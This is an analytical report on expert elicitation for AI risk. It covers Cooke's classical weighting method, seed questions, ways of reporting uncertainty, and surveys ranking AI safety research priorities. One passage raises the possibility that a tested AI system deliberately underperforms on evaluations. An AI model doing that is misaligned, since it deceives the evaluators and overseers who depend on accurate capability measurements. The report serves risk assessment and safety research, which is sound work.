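- T = 20 × (0.3 ln 6 + 0.2 ln 0.444 + 0.2 ln 0.444 + 0.3 ln 6) = 15.0
- Calibration score = 0.002

A colleague with counts of 0, 5, 5 and 0 has T = 20 × ln(0.5/0.45) = 2.1 and a score of 0.55. Bias also lowers the score. An expert whose ranges always contain the truth, but always in the lower half (0, 10, 0, 0), scores only 0.001.

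Experts can avoid misses by giving very wide ranges, so the model adds an information score, which rises as an expert's ranges narrow. For each question, the analysts take the span from the lowest to the highest value among the experts' answers and the true answer, and extend it by 10% at each end. They then calculate Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ), where rₖ is the fraction of the span that band k takes up, and average this over the seeds. On a span of 0 to 100, an expert who answers 10, 20 and 40 scores 0.88, while one who answers 5, 30 and 80 scores 0.15.

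An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score, and is zero if the calibration score falls below a cutoff. Suppose the overconfident expert above has an average information score of 0.88 and her better-calibrated colleague has one of 0.15. Multiplying these by their calibration scores gives 0.0016 and 0.081, so the colleague gets 98% of the weight even before any cutoff applies. Narrow ranges can't make up for poor calibration, as Cooke intends, and he says information should mainly separate experts who are about equally well calibrated.

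The analysts try each possible cutoff, score the resulting pool as if it were another expert, and keep the cutoff whose pool has the highest product of the two scores. This often leaves most of the panel with no weight. In 12 of Colson and Cooke's 33 panels, the most widely used version of the method gave one expert all the weight.

With few seed questions, the scheme doesn't always reward experts for reporting honestly on each one, an issue Clemen (2008) raises in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*. The expert with counts of 0, 5, 5 and 0 could raise her calibration score from 0.55 to 0.68 by deliberately missing one question, since 1, 4, 5 and 0 is closer to the expected pattern. Cooke's proofs that the scheme rewards honesty apply to average frequencies over a long run of questions. Few experts are likely to try this, though those with a stake in the result have a motive.

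### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

One argument for giving some experts more weight is that their calibration differs widely. In Cooke and colleagues' data, about three-quarters of the 530 experts had calibration scores below 0.05. In the 33 earlier panels, the best expert's score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's.

Bad luck could produce some of that spread. To test this, Cooke and colleagues took 49 panels and shuffled the answers to each seed question among the panel's members, 1,000 times per panel. If the differences were due to luck, only two or three of the 49 real panels should have an average calibration score above the 95th percentile of their shuffled versions, but 20 did. They estimate that luck alone could explain the differences in about one panel in five.

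It is harder to show that weights based on these differences improve answers to new questions. In early comparisons, performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. However, *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that those comparisons used the same seed questions to set and judge the weights, and judged them by the same product that defines them.

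Colson and Cooke used cross-validation to avoid scoring the pools on the same questions used to set the weights. They calculated weights from 80% of a panel's seed questions, scored the weighted and equal-weight pools on the remaining 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. A panel with ten seed questions has 45 splits, each with two questions for scoring.

| | 33 panels (Colson and Cooke) | 49 panels (Cooke and colleagues) |
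|---|---|---|
| Panels in which performance weights won | 26 | 42 |
| Typical ratio of their combined score to that of equal weights | 1.44 | 1.63 |

The larger set includes the smaller one, so the second column is an update rather than a replication. On the 33 panels, the ratio had been 3.36 when the same questions served both purposes, so most of the apparent gain disappeared on new questions. One panel, on errors by flight crews, had a ratio of 7.5, and without it the average of 1.44 drops to about 1.37.

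The remaining gain from performance weights comes from narrower ranges. In the 49 panels, performance weights had a mean calibration score of 0.43 on the held-out questions, compared with 0.54 for equal weights, but their information scores were higher. Doubling the information score corresponds roughly to halving the width of a 90% range. Multiplying the two scores therefore favours performance weights. Someone who mainly fears being unprepared for a rare disaster might reasonably prefer the wider, slightly better-calibrated ranges from equal weights.

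Some evidence for performance weighting doesn't depend on the product of scores. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues cross-validated 62 studies and found that the performance-weighted pool's median was closer to the truth than the equal-weighted pool's in 74% of 75 million predictions. The 74% is much less certain than it looks, because the predictions come from repeatedly splitting the same 62 studies.

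The critics' own tests were less favourable. Clemen removed one seed at a time in 14 studies and predicted it from the others. Performance weights did better in nine, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng used the same approach on 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights, then on 40 studies and found none. Cooke (2008) called performance beyond the seed questions the most important issue Clemen had raised, but he argues that removing one question at a time is biased. In his example, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and the record has as many heads as tails. The experts deserve equal weight, but removing one tail makes the record favour the first expert four to one. The pool then gives heads a 68% chance and is tested on the missing tail. The bias is real, but the example uses a simpler weighting formula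 and a perfectly balanced record, so it doesn't show how large the bias is in an actual panel.

Cooke also found that Lin and Cheng's figures often disagreed with the published ones for the same studies, and that in six cases he could not tell which study they had used. This weakens the critics' evidence, but Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both of the reports in the table.

The weights in a single study can be very unstable, whatever the average gain. A 2018 panel on ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. When Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights from every possible set of 13 seed questions, eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of those eight the weight ranged from 0 to 1. They conclude that cross-validation supports the method, not any particular set of weights. Equal weights avoid this problem. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) make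 this point in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, citing the psychologists Bolger and Rowe.

*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tested panels of language models and found that simple averaging was competitive when every model was strong, but Cooke's weights had a clearer advantage when the panel included unreliable ones. Human panels may work the same way. If so, weights are most useful to an organiser who can't tell in advance which members are unreliable.

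### Seed questions about AI

Seeds have to come from the experts' own field. In an early experiment, teachers at a technical college scored better than their students on technical questions, but the two groups did about equally well on general knowledge. A quiz about populations and rivers would therefore reveal little about who understands cyberattacks. For a panel on AI-assisted attacks, organisers could use questions like these:

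| Possible seed question | When the answer is known | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Score of a named model on a benchmark run that nobody has published | Immediately | A panel member may have seen the result |
| Success rate of each group in an uplift trial now under way | Weeks or months | Few trials exist, and each supplies only a few numbers |
| How many of 20 professional testers will break into a simulated hospital network | Months | Someone must pay for the exercise |
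| Number of AI-assisted frauds added to a named database next quarter | Three months | The count depends on reporting habits |

AI companies and government institutes hold many unpublished results, so they could produce ten seed questions within days. An outside funder would need their cooperation or would have to wait. The panels in Colson and Cooke's data used 7 to 17 seed questions, and adding ten to a 15-question elicitation would make it two-thirds longer.

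A less obvious flaw in a set of benchmark scores is that the chi-squared test treats the seeds as independent, and one model's scores on ten benchmarks are far from independent. If the model turns out to be much stronger than people expected, all ten true answers may fall in the experts' top band, and a sensible expert who made one mistake gets the score of someone who made ten. Calleo (2026) simulated related seeds in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* and found that the usual score rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts at a threshold meant to reject 5%. Calleo also estimates that, in three social-science studies, 18 to 21 seeds carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Adding more seeds of the same kind soon stops helping. Under Calleo's model, if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them carries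 more information than about 15 independent seeds. A panel on AI should therefore mix models, tasks and types of question, even if benchmark scores are the easiest to obtain.

Without seeds, analysts can still check whether experts' answers are coherent. In their cybersecurity study, Murray and colleagues measured whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's consensus. They say this doesn't measure calibration against the truth. It would penalise a confident expert who was right when everyone else was wrong. There is also a lack of ready-made seeds. Jackson and colleagues note that ForecastBench, a public comparison of human and machine forecasters, doesn't yet cover the technical questions that matter most for AI risk.

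The larger doubt is whether skill on seed questions carries over to questions about catastrophe. On the two of the 33 panels that covered related subjects, performance weights had a ratio of 2.0 (human dose-response to bioterror agents) and 1.3 (terrorism). But both figures come from held-out seed questions, and nobody has scored those panels on the questions the sponsors cared about. Cooke and colleagues accept that the cross-validation results might not extend to the target questions if differences between experts arise from something specific to the seed questions.

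Seed questions about benchmark scores can show whether an expert's 90% ranges are the right width, but not whether she can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk, as questions about mass casualties require. Suppose she gives 1% to each of 100 unrelated events and none of them happens. A perfectly calibrated expert would see that result 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), so it is only weak evidence that her estimates are too high. With about 300 such events, the probability that none happens would fall to 5%.

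Accuracy on seed questions more plausibly carries over to some steps of a risk model than to others. Trials measure things very similar to how often novices finish a laboratory task with AI help, so seed questions from those trials are relevant to that step. No available seed question is similar to how many groups will attempt mass murder, and good forecasts of benchmark scores are no reason to trust someone's estimate of that number. On present evidence, a funder would do best to use equal weights for the main result. Where there are at least ten varied seed questions close to the question being asked, it is worth also calculating the performance-weighted answer and looking into any case where it changes the choice of test.

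## How should the uncertainty in expert estimates be reported?

Suppose a panel estimates a 20% chance of a successful attack on a hospital. That estimate could reflect at least four sources of uncertainty, and each requires a different response.

| Source of uncertainty | Example | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| One expert's own uncertainty | She thinks that between 5% and 40% of attacks would succeed | Test results |
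| Disagreement between experts | Half say 2% and half say 38%, for different reasons | Finding out what divides them and testing it |
| Different readings of the question | Half count any break-in as a success, and half count only a 24-hour loss of records | Rewording the question and asking again |
| Doubt about the risk model | Attackers may have a route that the model leaves out | Reviewing the model and comparing it with real attacks |

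An average doesn't show whether experts agree or why they differ. Ten experts average 20% if they all say 20%, but also if five say 2% and five say 38%. That split might reflect a disagreement about the attackers or just different readings of the question. If they only read the question differently, a funder who sees only the average might spend $1m on a test when an email to clarify the question could have been enough.

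Comparing the two rounds of an elicitation helps distinguish disagreement from misunderstanding. In the reef study, Hemming and colleagues clarified two ambiguous questions before the second round. If answers converge after such a clarification, some of the earlier spread probably came from the wording, although the experts may also have been swayed by one another's arguments. If the answers stay apart and the written reasons show that everyone pictured the same attack, the disagreement is probably real.

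### Putting ranges on a common level

Analysts who use IDEA stretch or shrink each expert's range proportionally so that all the ranges have the same level of confidence. If an expert's best guess is 10% and she is 60% confident in a range of 5% to 20%, her 80% range becomes 3.3% to 23.3%.

This linear rule is crude. At 100% confidence it would give a range of 1.7% to 26.7%, but few people who gave those answers would rule out a success rate of 30%. If the expert's uncertainty followed a bell curve, going from 60% to 80% confidence would widen her range by about half, whereas the rule widens it by a third. The rule can also give a lower bound of zero to an expert who never suggested that success was impossible, such as one who says 0.5%, 2% and 6% with 50% confidence.

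Hemming and colleagues use the rule to draw comparable charts for the discussion. In their experience, fitting a curve instead makes little difference to the charts or to what people say about them, so the rule is good enough for that purpose. It is less suitable for a risk model, where the extremes can matter a great deal. For a risk model, analysts can instead fit a curve to each expert's original answers.

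### From a range to a distribution

For probabilities, Murray and colleagues fit a Beta distribution, a curve that covers only the values from 0 to 1. Two parameters, α and β, set its shape:

- Mean = α/(α + β)
- Peak = (α − 1)/(α + β − 2), if both parameters are above 1

For the expert who said 5%, 10% and 20%, α = 2 and β = 10 fit well. The curve peaks at 10% and puts 58% of its probability between 5% and 20%, close to the 60% she stated. Its middle 80% runs from about 5% to 31%, so it allows for higher success rates than the linear rule did.

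The mean of this curve is 17%, well above her best guess of 10%, because the curve has a long right tail. IDEA doesn't define "best guess", and Murray and colleagues take it to be the most likely value, the curve's peak. If she meant the median, a curve that fits her range about equally well has a mean of 12%. If she meant the mean, it is simply 10%. The same four answers would therefore give the risk model an expected 17, 12 or 10 successes in 100 attacks, depending on what she meant.

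A sentence in the instructions can prevent this. *Health Opportunity Costs*, an elicitation on health spending, asked for the most likely value because experts generally find it easier to report than a mean or a median. *Update of the Scientific Opinion on the risks to plant health*, a European assessment of a plant disease, used SHELF, which asks for specific percentiles instead. It also had the experts review the fitted curve, which panels on AI could easily do too. An expert may well object on learning that her curve implies a 10% chance of a success rate above 31%.

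Quantities such as the cost of an attack have no natural upper limit. For these, Murray and colleagues use the PERT distribution, a Beta curve stretched between a minimum a and a maximum b. If m is the most likely value, then

mean = (a + 4m + b)/6

With a minimum loss of $0.2m, a most likely loss of $1m and a maximum of $7m, the mean is $1.87m. The analysts adjust a and b until the curve matches the range and confidence the expert gave.

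A simulation that uses this curve can't produce a loss above $7m. Murray and colleagues warn that their ranges describe uncertainty about the average, not the variation between individual cases. An expert can say that the average attack costs between $0.5m and $3m and still believe that one attack could cost $50m. If rare, enormous losses make up much of the total, the method will probably underestimate the risk, so Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such losses separately.

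### Keeping opposed camps apart

Averaging the experts' distributions produces a mixture distribution. Analysts can simulate it by picking an expert at random, drawing a value from that expert's distribution, and repeating this thousands of times. Suppose five experts give a 90% range of 2% to 10% for the success rate, five give 50% to 70%, and a laboratory has promised to add controls if the rate exceeds 45%. About half the draws come from each group, so the mixture gives a roughly even chance that the laboratory will need the controls. Averaging the ends of the ranges instead would give 26% to 40%, which suggests that it won't need them.

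Murray and colleagues build mixtures in this way, and in each draw they take the values for every step of the risk model from the same expert. An expert who thinks AI helps a lot with one step often thinks it helps with the others too, and picking a new expert at random for each step would lose that pattern, which can change the result. For example, if one expert gives each step of a three-step attack a 50% chance of success and another gives each step 5%, their probabilities for the whole attack are 12.5% and 0.0125%, which average 6.3%. Picking an expert separately for each step would give an average of 27.5% cubed, or 2.1%.

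A chart of the mixture would show a split like the one between the two groups of experts in the Cybench pilot, but readers would also need the experts' reasons to understand why the groups disagreed.

### Doubts that the ranges leave out

Experts assume that the risk model is right when they give their ranges, so even a very wide range does not account for the possibility that the model is wrong. Murray and colleagues concede that their models may omit some routes to a successful attack. If a model lists two independent routes with chances of 10% and 5%, the chance that at least one works is 14.5%. Including a third independent route that the model omitted, also with a 5% chance, raises this to 18.8%.

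The models also treat the number of attackers as unrelated to their chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more people. Suppose a new AI model has a 50% chance of being useful to criminals. If it is useful, there will be 200 attacks with a 10% success rate. If it isn't, there will be 100 attacks with a 2% success rate. The expected number of successful attacks is 11, but multiplying the average number of attacks (150) by the average success rate (6%) gives only 9.

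An error in the test results could matter more than either of these. Testers may fail to draw out everything an AI system can do, or the system may deliberately underperform. Murray and colleagues think that if analysts included this possibility, it would affect the results more than any other number in the model, because it would lower all the risk estimates at once. Analysts can't turn every such doubt into a probability, but they can list the main assumptions, change them one at a time and publish the results.

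### Describing ignorance without a single probability

Some analysts object to using a single probability at all. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief published in May by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, argues that probability suits randomness better than ignorance, and that ignorance dominates the debate about AI catastrophe. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of such a catastrophe.)

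Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides. One has a star and two are blank. He borrows two terms from the mathematical theory of evidence to describe the chance of rolling a star:

- Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim. One side in six certainly has a star, so Belief is 17%.
- Plausibility is what remains after removing the evidence against it. Two sides certainly have no star, so Plausibility is 67%.

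Lohn records an estimate as three numbers that sum to one: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance, which is the gap between the lowest and highest probabilities the event could have. Suppose someone has seen three sides of a six-sided die, and one of them has a star. The numbers for rolling a star are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. To get a single probability, Lohn divides the first number by the sum of the first two. This gives 33%, the share of stars among the sides already seen.

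Two experts can then give the same probability for very different reasons. Both [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] give 25%, but the first expert claims to have all the relevant evidence and the second has almost none. A funder should want to know which is which, because the second expert could learn far more from new evidence.

Lohn applies this to a study in which people concerned about AI gave a 25% probability of existential catastrophe by 2100, and sceptics gave 0.1%. Despite the 250-fold difference, both groups could in theory hold the same Belief of 0.05% and disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much they don't know. He doubts they did, since their stated arguments imply different Beliefs, but nobody had asked either group for its Belief.

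Combining experts is harder. Suppose two experts with independent evidence give catastrophe 15% and 20%. The answer depends on what the rest of each expert's 100% means and on how the analysts treat conflict between them:

| Meaning of the remaining 85% and 80% | Treatment of conflict | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | No conflict arises | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty that no catastrophe will occur | Discard it and rescale the rest (Dempster's rule) | 4.2% | 4.2% |
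| Certainty that no catastrophe will occur | Count it as ignorance (Yager's rule) | 3% | 32% |

Lohn acknowledges that such varied and sometimes strange results are an important shortcoming. The 4.2% also depends on an assumption that is easy to miss, which is that both experts started at 50%. Dempster's rule here gives the same answer as probability theory would in that case. Experts who moved from 50% to 15% and 20% saw reassuring evidence, so combining it lowers the estimate further. If both had started at 10%, their evidence would have been alarming, and combining it would give 28%.

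The conversion to a probability has a similar problem. An expert with some evidence for catastrophe and none against it, [0.2, 0, 0.8], gets a probability of 100%. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would give her 60%, but it would also raise the earlier, poorly informed expert's probability from 25% to 50%. The probability therefore depends on a choice about how to treat the ignorance.

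### Bands that span orders of magnitude

Experts can also avoid false precision by giving probabilities in broad bands. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts methods from the nuclear and aerospace industries. Assessors place each risk in one band for likelihood and another for severity. The bands can span orders of magnitude. Examples of casualties, economic damage and environmental damage help assessors choose the same severity band for the same harm.

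Wisakanto and colleagues put breadth ahead of precision in their framework, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. This makes bands useful for a first look at 50 possible harms, when nobody has time to elicit a distribution for each.

Bands work less well for measuring uplift. Suppose one band covers 1% to 10% and the next covers 10% to 100%. A rise in attackers' success rate from 7% to 12% moves the risk up a band, while a larger rise, from 2% to 9%, does not. Multiplying bands also makes them wider. If three steps each have a probability between 1% and 10%, their combined probability is between 0.0001% and 0.1%, a thousandfold range.

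Unlike Lohn's three numbers, a band also does not separate knowledge from ignorance. An assessor who has measured a 5% success rate and one who has guessed it will choose the same band. Wisakanto and colleagues deal with this by requiring assessors to document the quality of the evidence, the main assumptions and how much the result depends on them.

### The case for keeping precise probabilities

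Nobody seems to have published a detailed reply to Lohn, but defenders of ordinary probability have several answers. One is that a decision implies a probability whether or not anyone states it. Suppose a safeguard costs $10m and would prevent a $100m loss. It is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 10%. A Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32% don't show whether the chance is above 10%, but the laboratory must still decide whether to buy the safeguard. If it buys on grounds of expected cost, it is acting as if the probability were above 10%.

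Defenders can also say that probability can already express ignorance, using a distribution over an unknown frequency. Suppose each unseen side of Lohn's die independently has a one-in-three chance of bearing a star. The long-run share of stars is then 17% with probability 0.30, 33% with probability 0.44, 50% with probability 0.22, and 67% with probability 0.04. The lowest and highest shares are Lohn's Belief and Plausibility, but the distribution also gives the probability of each share. Its mean, 33%, is the probability of a star on the next roll.

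Lohn objects that distributions impose a structure that the evidence rarely justifies, and the one-in-three chance here is indeed an assumption. But a funder choosing between tests needs such an assumption. To decide whether to pay for a look at another side, the funder must know how likely the look is to reveal a star, and Belief and Plausibility alone don't give that probability.

Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, recommend asking for an event's frequency when the event can be repeated, because a range then describes uncertainty about something that people could in principle measure. One example is the share of 100 hospital attacks that succeed. For a one-off event such as human extinction, bounds on the probability have no clear meaning in ordinary probability theory, since no observation could show that the true probability lay between 5% and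 20%. Hanea and colleagues would still ask for bounds, to make experts think harder about their best estimate, but would use only the best estimate in later calculations. They admit that this benefit is intuitively sensible but that researchers have not tested it enough.

A single probability is also easier to check. If experts give 10% to each of 100 unrelated events and 30 happen, the estimates were too low. A Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32% for each event would fit that result, but would fit almost as well if only four events had happened. Lohn accepts that probabilities may be more accurate because analysts have had more practice calibrating them, but says his main aim is to communicate risk better.

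For ranking tests, the defenders have the better case wherever a step of the risk model has a meaningful frequency. Lohn says that probabilistic methods often suit cyber intrusions, which are common enough to provide statistics. His proposal is more useful for questions such as loss of human control. He would still ask experts for a probability, but would also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and, separately, how strong the evidence is that it won't. This adds little work, since it only means asking two more questions.

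### What to publish

A reader should be able to check the result and recalculate it under different assumptions. The invented entries below show the minimum information a reader would need to do this for the hospital question.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact question | How many of 100 such groups would succeed within 30 days, with the full definitions of attacker, target, access, defences and success |
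| Panel | Ten people recruited and eight finished; each person's field and any conflict of interest |
| Individual answers | Lowest, highest and best estimates and confidence, under code names, for both rounds |
| Reasons | The main arguments for high and low estimates, and why people changed their minds |
| Pooling rule | Equal-weight mixture; best guess defined as the most likely value |
| Exclusions | Two experts whose employers may bid for the work; the mean is 18% with them and 12% without them |
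| Model assumptions | No unlisted routes of attack; the expected loss if this is wrong |

Each expert should keep the same code name throughout, so that readers can see whether one person gives the highest answer to every question. For a question about starfish, Hemming and colleagues chart each anonymous answer from both rounds. They mark the people who withdrew and exclude them from the group averages. *Health Opportunity Costs* kept answers anonymous but recorded the experts' organisations or clinical fields, so that the researchers could study differences between experts. On a panel of eight AI specialists, an employer's name might identify someone, so it is safer to publish only the field.

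The reasons given for an estimate should include any weaknesses in the evidence. In a model of ransomware attacks on small firms, Murray and colleagues put the chance that attackers can run their code on the victim's computers at 50%, with a range of 20% to 90%. They list the statistics and arguments behind the estimate and warn that the source material is weak, so someone with better data would know which number to replace.

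If excluding two people or changing the pooling rule alters which testing programme comes first, the report should say so beside the ranking. With the individual answers, others can try changes the analysts did not consider. For instance, the reef study averaged the ends of people's ranges, which Cooke and colleagues regard as a severe mistake. Anyone with the individual answers could redo the calculation with a mixture. Eight experts answering 15 questions over two rounds produce 960 numbers, which fit in a small spreadsheet.

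## Is it enough to ask experts which risks or tests matter most?

Eliciting a distribution for every step of a risk model takes weeks. Giving experts a list of risks or types of test and asking which matter most would be much quicker. Two recent studies of AI did roughly this, one with 53 experts and one with 272. A funder can use their results to shorten a long list, but not to choose between two good proposals.

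### How testers and funders choose now

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the UK government's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, chose what to test. It tested systems that were likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using the computing power spent on training as a guide, and admitted that this could miss other dangerous systems. The risks it listed were chemical, biological and cyber misuse, harm to individuals and society, systems that act without supervision, and weak safeguards. It generally picked the risks with the greatest potential for harm, and also favoured subjects where a government has special expertise and its work would not duplicate other people's.

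This rule is incomplete because the largest risk may not be the one most worth testing next. Still, the Institute has a sensible way to ration expensive tests. Staff run automated tests first, which take a few days. If these show a worrying jump in ability, staff spend one or two weeks testing by hand. Only a serious finding at that stage leads to full red-teaming or an uplift study, which can take several weeks. This saves money if the earlier tests rarely miss a danger that the later ones would catch, but the Institute says nobody yet knows how far that is true.

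Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, invited proposals for capability evaluations until April 2025 and expected to give grants of $0.2m to $5m. A new benchmark had to measure something relevant to a global catastrophe, resemble the real task closely enough that scores would predict real performance, and be hard enough that models would not soon reach the maximum score. These criteria cover whether a test will be informative more fully than the Institute's rule does.

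The two organisations' lists differ. Open Philanthropy was most interested in AI systems that can automate AI research, win in unfamiliar adversarial settings, undermine human oversight or carry out cyberattacks. Its list has no separate heading for biology, partly because it treats skill at AI research as a proxy for skill at other research. Neither organisation gave probabilities that would explain its choices.

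AI companies also run tests, often under published safety frameworks that set out how they will handle catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Scores for risk modelling ranged from 4% to 41%. Most companies tracked two to four kinds of risk and did not explain why they had left out others. None published a probability or severity for any of its risk models.

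Murray also led the work on the six-step risk-modelling method, so he and his colleagues could be expected to mark companies down for lacking one. They judged documents rather than conduct, so a company with good private risk models could score badly. Anthropic has replaced its framework since the assessment. But without published probabilities, outsiders can't check why a company tests for one danger rather than another.

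Publicity may also influence the choice. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that journalists and AI companies both like dramatic findings about what a model can do, and that a behaviour seen in 1% of trials makes almost as good a headline as one seen in 50%. This gives testers a reason to look for striking abilities instead of measuring how often a model misbehaves. The argument is plausible, but Leicht gives no data on what testers choose.

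### What the EU asks companies to estimate

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security. According to a statement on ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu by the experts who led the drafting, the Code is voluntary and gives providers of the most advanced models a way to comply with the EU's AI Act.

The first step is to list the large-scale risks, which the Code calls systemic. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), which compares the Code with eight developers' policies, describes this as a structured process that takes account of data from outside the model. According to CSET, companies then model how each risk could lead to harm, use that work to design their tests, and estimate the risk's probability and severity.

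Companies have some freedom in how they express the estimate. Validaitor, a firm that sells compliance services, lists a risk matrix and a probability distribution as acceptable formats. A risk matrix is a grid of likelihood and severity categories, so a company could presumably comply by marking a risk as "unlikely" and "severe". That would satisfy a regulator but would not help a funder much in comparing tests.

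The requirements may become more demanding. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports a proposal that companies use structured forecasting to estimate when their systems will exceed the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. The Commission is also considering industry-wide aggregates of these forecasts. Companies would eventually learn whether the forecasts were right, so the questions could double as seed questions. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that at a later meeting, on 17 July 2026, officials and companies discussed including information from real-world use in risk assessments.

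### Scoring research by importance and tractability

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security. Fifty-three took part between December 2024 and March 2025. They chose the fields they knew and said how far they agreed with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

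- Importance: solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10bn of economic damage.
- Tractability: an extra $10m over two years would produce significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues averaged the answers to each question and multiplied the two averages to get a score out of 25, which they call promise. They dropped 29 areas that had fewer than three answers to either question. These are the six highest scores:

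| Area | Promise | Importance | Tractability | People answering each question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the abilities of larger models | 21.25 | 5.00 | 4.25 | 3 and 4 |
| CBRN evaluations | 20.22 | 4.67 | 4.33 | 3 |
| Evaluations of deception and persuasion | 20.19 | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 19.70 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Evaluations of cyber capabilities | 19.13 | 4.50 | 4.25 | 4 |
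| Detecting hidden capabilities | 18.59 | 4.38 | 4.25 | 16 |

O'Brien and colleagues count six of the top ten areas as evaluations of dangerous capabilities. A funder with proposals for biology, deception and cyber tests would find all three subjects in the top five and might be tempted to fund them in that order.

One person's answer could change that order. Four people rated cyber evaluations. If one of them had rated importance a point higher, the promise score (importance × tractability) would have been 4.75 × 4.25 = 20.19, level with deception and above agent monitoring. If one had rated tractability a point lower, the score would have been 4.50 × 4.00 = 18.00, and cyber evaluations would have come joint ninth. Three people rated the importance of the area in first place, and all gave it the top mark. A fourth who answered 3 would have lowered its promise score to 19.13, the same as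 the actual score for cyber evaluations.

A rough calculation shows how much of the gap between agent monitoring and cyber evaluations could be noise. Assume that individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, which is plausible for averages this close to the maximum. If n people rate both questions and their average answers are I and T, and errors in the two averages are independent, then

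standard error of promise ≈ (0.7/√n) × √(I² + T²)

- Cyber evaluations (n = 4): 0.35 × 6.19 = 2.2
- Agent monitoring (n = 9): 0.23 × 6.29 = 1.5
- Gap between them: √(2.2² + 1.5²) = 2.6

The observed gap is 0.58, less than a quarter of its standard error. Someone with no prior view would still give about a 41% chance that cyber evaluations deserve the higher score. Even the gap between first place (21.25) and fifteenth (17.00) is about 1.3 standard errors, which is not statistically significant by the usual threshold.

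A small discrepancy in the survey report shows how one more answer could change the ranking. The results table gives multi-agent security an average tractability of 4.00 from six people. In the discussion, O'Brien and colleagues give 4.14, which is what the average would be if a seventh person had answered 5. Using the second figure moves the area from eighth place to sixth.

Recruiting more people would reduce the noise, but different people would still judge each area. Cyber specialists may mark more harshly than biologists, or each group may favour its own subject. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the bias should be more uniform across areas when everyone rates their own field. That would be true only if every field favoured itself about equally, which they could not check because the survey was anonymous.

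The scale also hides differences in the size of benefits. Work that would prevent 200 deaths and work that would prevent two million could both earn a 5 for importance. First place scores only 25% more than fifteenth, although the true benefits per dollar could differ a thousandfold. Agreement scales can fail to separate options at all. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 76 experts rated 27 safety measures, and at least 91% of them considered every measure technically feasible. Those answers are reassuring, but nobody could use them to choose between the measures.

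O'Brien and colleagues call their results directional and ask readers to treat them as one piece of evidence among many. They defend ranking on the grounds that funders without a comparison may follow the most visible laboratories and overlook better work elsewhere. They chose a budget of $10m over two years because a funder might face a decision on that scale, and they accept that this penalises slower or larger projects. Controlling who can use a model, and through what interface, scored 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability, and a government with $200m to spend might rank it very differently.

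### A Delphi study of 24 risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used more experts and asked them for probabilities. They recruited 272 people from 37 countries for three rounds of questionnaires between September and November 2025, and 214 (79%) completed all three. After each of the first two rounds, they showed participants charts of the group's answers and the reasons given, without names. Participants rated severity only for risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163 across the 24 risks.

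For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The levels covered ten kinds of harm, including damage to privacy and democracy, but deaths and money give an idea of the scale:

| Level | Deaths or casualties | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 | $1m to $100m |
| 4, severe | Up to 1 million | $100m to $10bn |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million | More than $100bn |

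The experts did this twice. In the first scenario, organisations and governments carry on as they are. In the second, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if current practice continues. The five with the highest average severity were:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, current practice (95% confidence interval) | Chance with mitigation |
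|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9% to 26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%) | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0% to 21.6%) | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1% to 24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9% to 18.1%) | 5% to 10% |

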